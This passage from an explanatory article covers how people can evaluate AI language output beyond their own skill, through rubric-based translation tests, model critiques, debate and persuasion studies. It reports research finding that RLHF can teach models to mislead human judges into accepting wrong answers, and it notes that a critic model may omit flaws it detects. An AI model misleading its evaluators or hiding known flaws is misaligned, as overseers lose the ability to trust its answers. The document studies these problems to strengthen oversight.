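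| Translation | Passed every rule | Gemma's overall rating | People's rating without the rules | People's rating with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.1% | 78.3 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 83.3 | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 87.2 | Not rated | Not rated |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 18.2% | 80.0 | 61.1 | 51.2 |
| Google Translate | 2.9% | 61.9 | 39.4 | 27.7 |

Gemma rated three of the systems above the human translations when it judged without the rules, but put the human translations far ahead when it judged with the rules. Zouhar and colleagues also found that different models ranked the systems more consistently when they used the rules, and usually favoured their own translations less.

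These figures don't mean that people translate twice as well as the best system. Contributors could submit an item only if the human translation passed and no more than two of about ten systems did. The same person wrote the human translation and the rules. Raters who didn't see the rules scored the human translations only 4.4 points higher than Gemini's, even though the items had been chosen because they were difficult for systems. Zouhar and colleagues say the test isn't meant to estimate how well a system translates a typical text.

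It does show that current systems have specific weaknesses, including systems that contributors didn't see while writing their items. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of those unseen systems, passed 21.0%.

A further experiment suggests that the models mostly didn't notice what made a sentence difficult. When they could see the rules before translating, their average pass rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8%. A rule sometimes gives away the solution, as with the nurses, but the result still shows that the models can usually write an acceptable translation once they know what to look for. When they had to write their own rules first, the rate reached only 12.9%.

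The same problem limits the people who write the rules, because a contributor can write a rule only for a mistake she recognises. If a system becomes better than its judges at noticing jokes, ambiguities and changes of tone, its remaining mistakes may be ones that nobody thinks to write a rule against. A system that passed all 3,456 items would have overcome every weakness the contributors had found, but this would not show that it was better than they are.

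### Help from critiques and debates

A model can point out mistakes so that people don't have to find them on their own. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that as tasks reach or exceed expert level, people may need a model's help to find errors at all.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* tested whether critiques written by a model help people evaluate summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws in summaries that other people had written to mislead. However, a critique helps only if the judge can confirm it, and a model may fail to mention flaws it can detect.

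In a *debate*, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. If one model lies, the other is supposed to expose it. This works only if a false claim is easier to refute than to defend, at least in front of a judge who hears both sides.

Early results were discouraging. Parrish and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave human judges two arguments written by other people, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments didn't make the judges more accurate.

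*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported much better results. Two models debated the answers to questions about a story that they had read but the human judges had not. The judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The debaters could quote the story to support their arguments, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

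The two studies differ in several ways, so they don't show exactly what makes debate work. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study lacked information rather than ability. They could have answered most of the questions if they had been allowed to read the story, and genuine quotations let them see part of it. A patient judging two treatments, however, may have access to all the relevant research and still not understand it.

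Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested this distinction in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, using weak language models as judges. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone. This is weak evidence about human judges, but it suggests that debate is better at giving judges missing facts than at making up for their lack of skill.

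### A system that is more persuasive than people

Some language tasks have results that people can measure without judging the language. For example, organisers can measure the success of a fundraising appeal by counting the money it raises.

Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) made this kind of comparison in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They report that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These comparison groups are much stronger than the crowd workers used in many earlier comparisons, and researchers can measure a system's effect without being better debaters than it is. The study is a preprint, but it is among the clearest evidence that a system can use language better than skilled people to change what others think and do.

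Persuading someone of a claim doesn't make it true, though, and a donation doesn't show that the charity deserved it. A very persuasive system may also be harder to evaluate on other tasks, because most evaluations depend on whether people accept its answers. The table gives an imaginary example of two equally accurate systems.

| | Ordinary system | More persuasive system |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 70% | 70% |
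| Right answers that the judge accepts | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 30% | 75% |
| All answers that the judge accepts | 72% | 89% |
| Accepted answers that are right | 87.5% | 74.7% |

The second system's approval rating is 17 points higher, although it has no more knowledge than the first. The judge's approval is also less informative for the second system, because one in four of the answers she accepts from it is wrong, compared with one in eight from the first.

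Training a model on people's approval can make it better at convincing them that its answers are right without making it better at answering correctly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found this effect on reading questions and programming tasks. People with limited time to check the answers also accepted more of the wrong ones after this training.

This seems to conflict with Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters helped judges. But in a debate, if a persuasive system makes a wrong answer sound right, an equally persuasive opponent can explain what is wrong with it. A chatbot that advises a patient usually has no opponent, and neither does a model whose essay goes to a single marker.

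Evaluators can measure how much persuasion sways judges before relying on their approval. They could take questions with known answers and randomly assign the system to argue for the right answer or a wrong one. If judges accept 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, their approval is still useful evidence that an answer is correct. If they accept 90% of both, their approval shows only that the system is convincing. This test works only on questions that somebody can already answer, and judges may be easier to mislead on harder ones.
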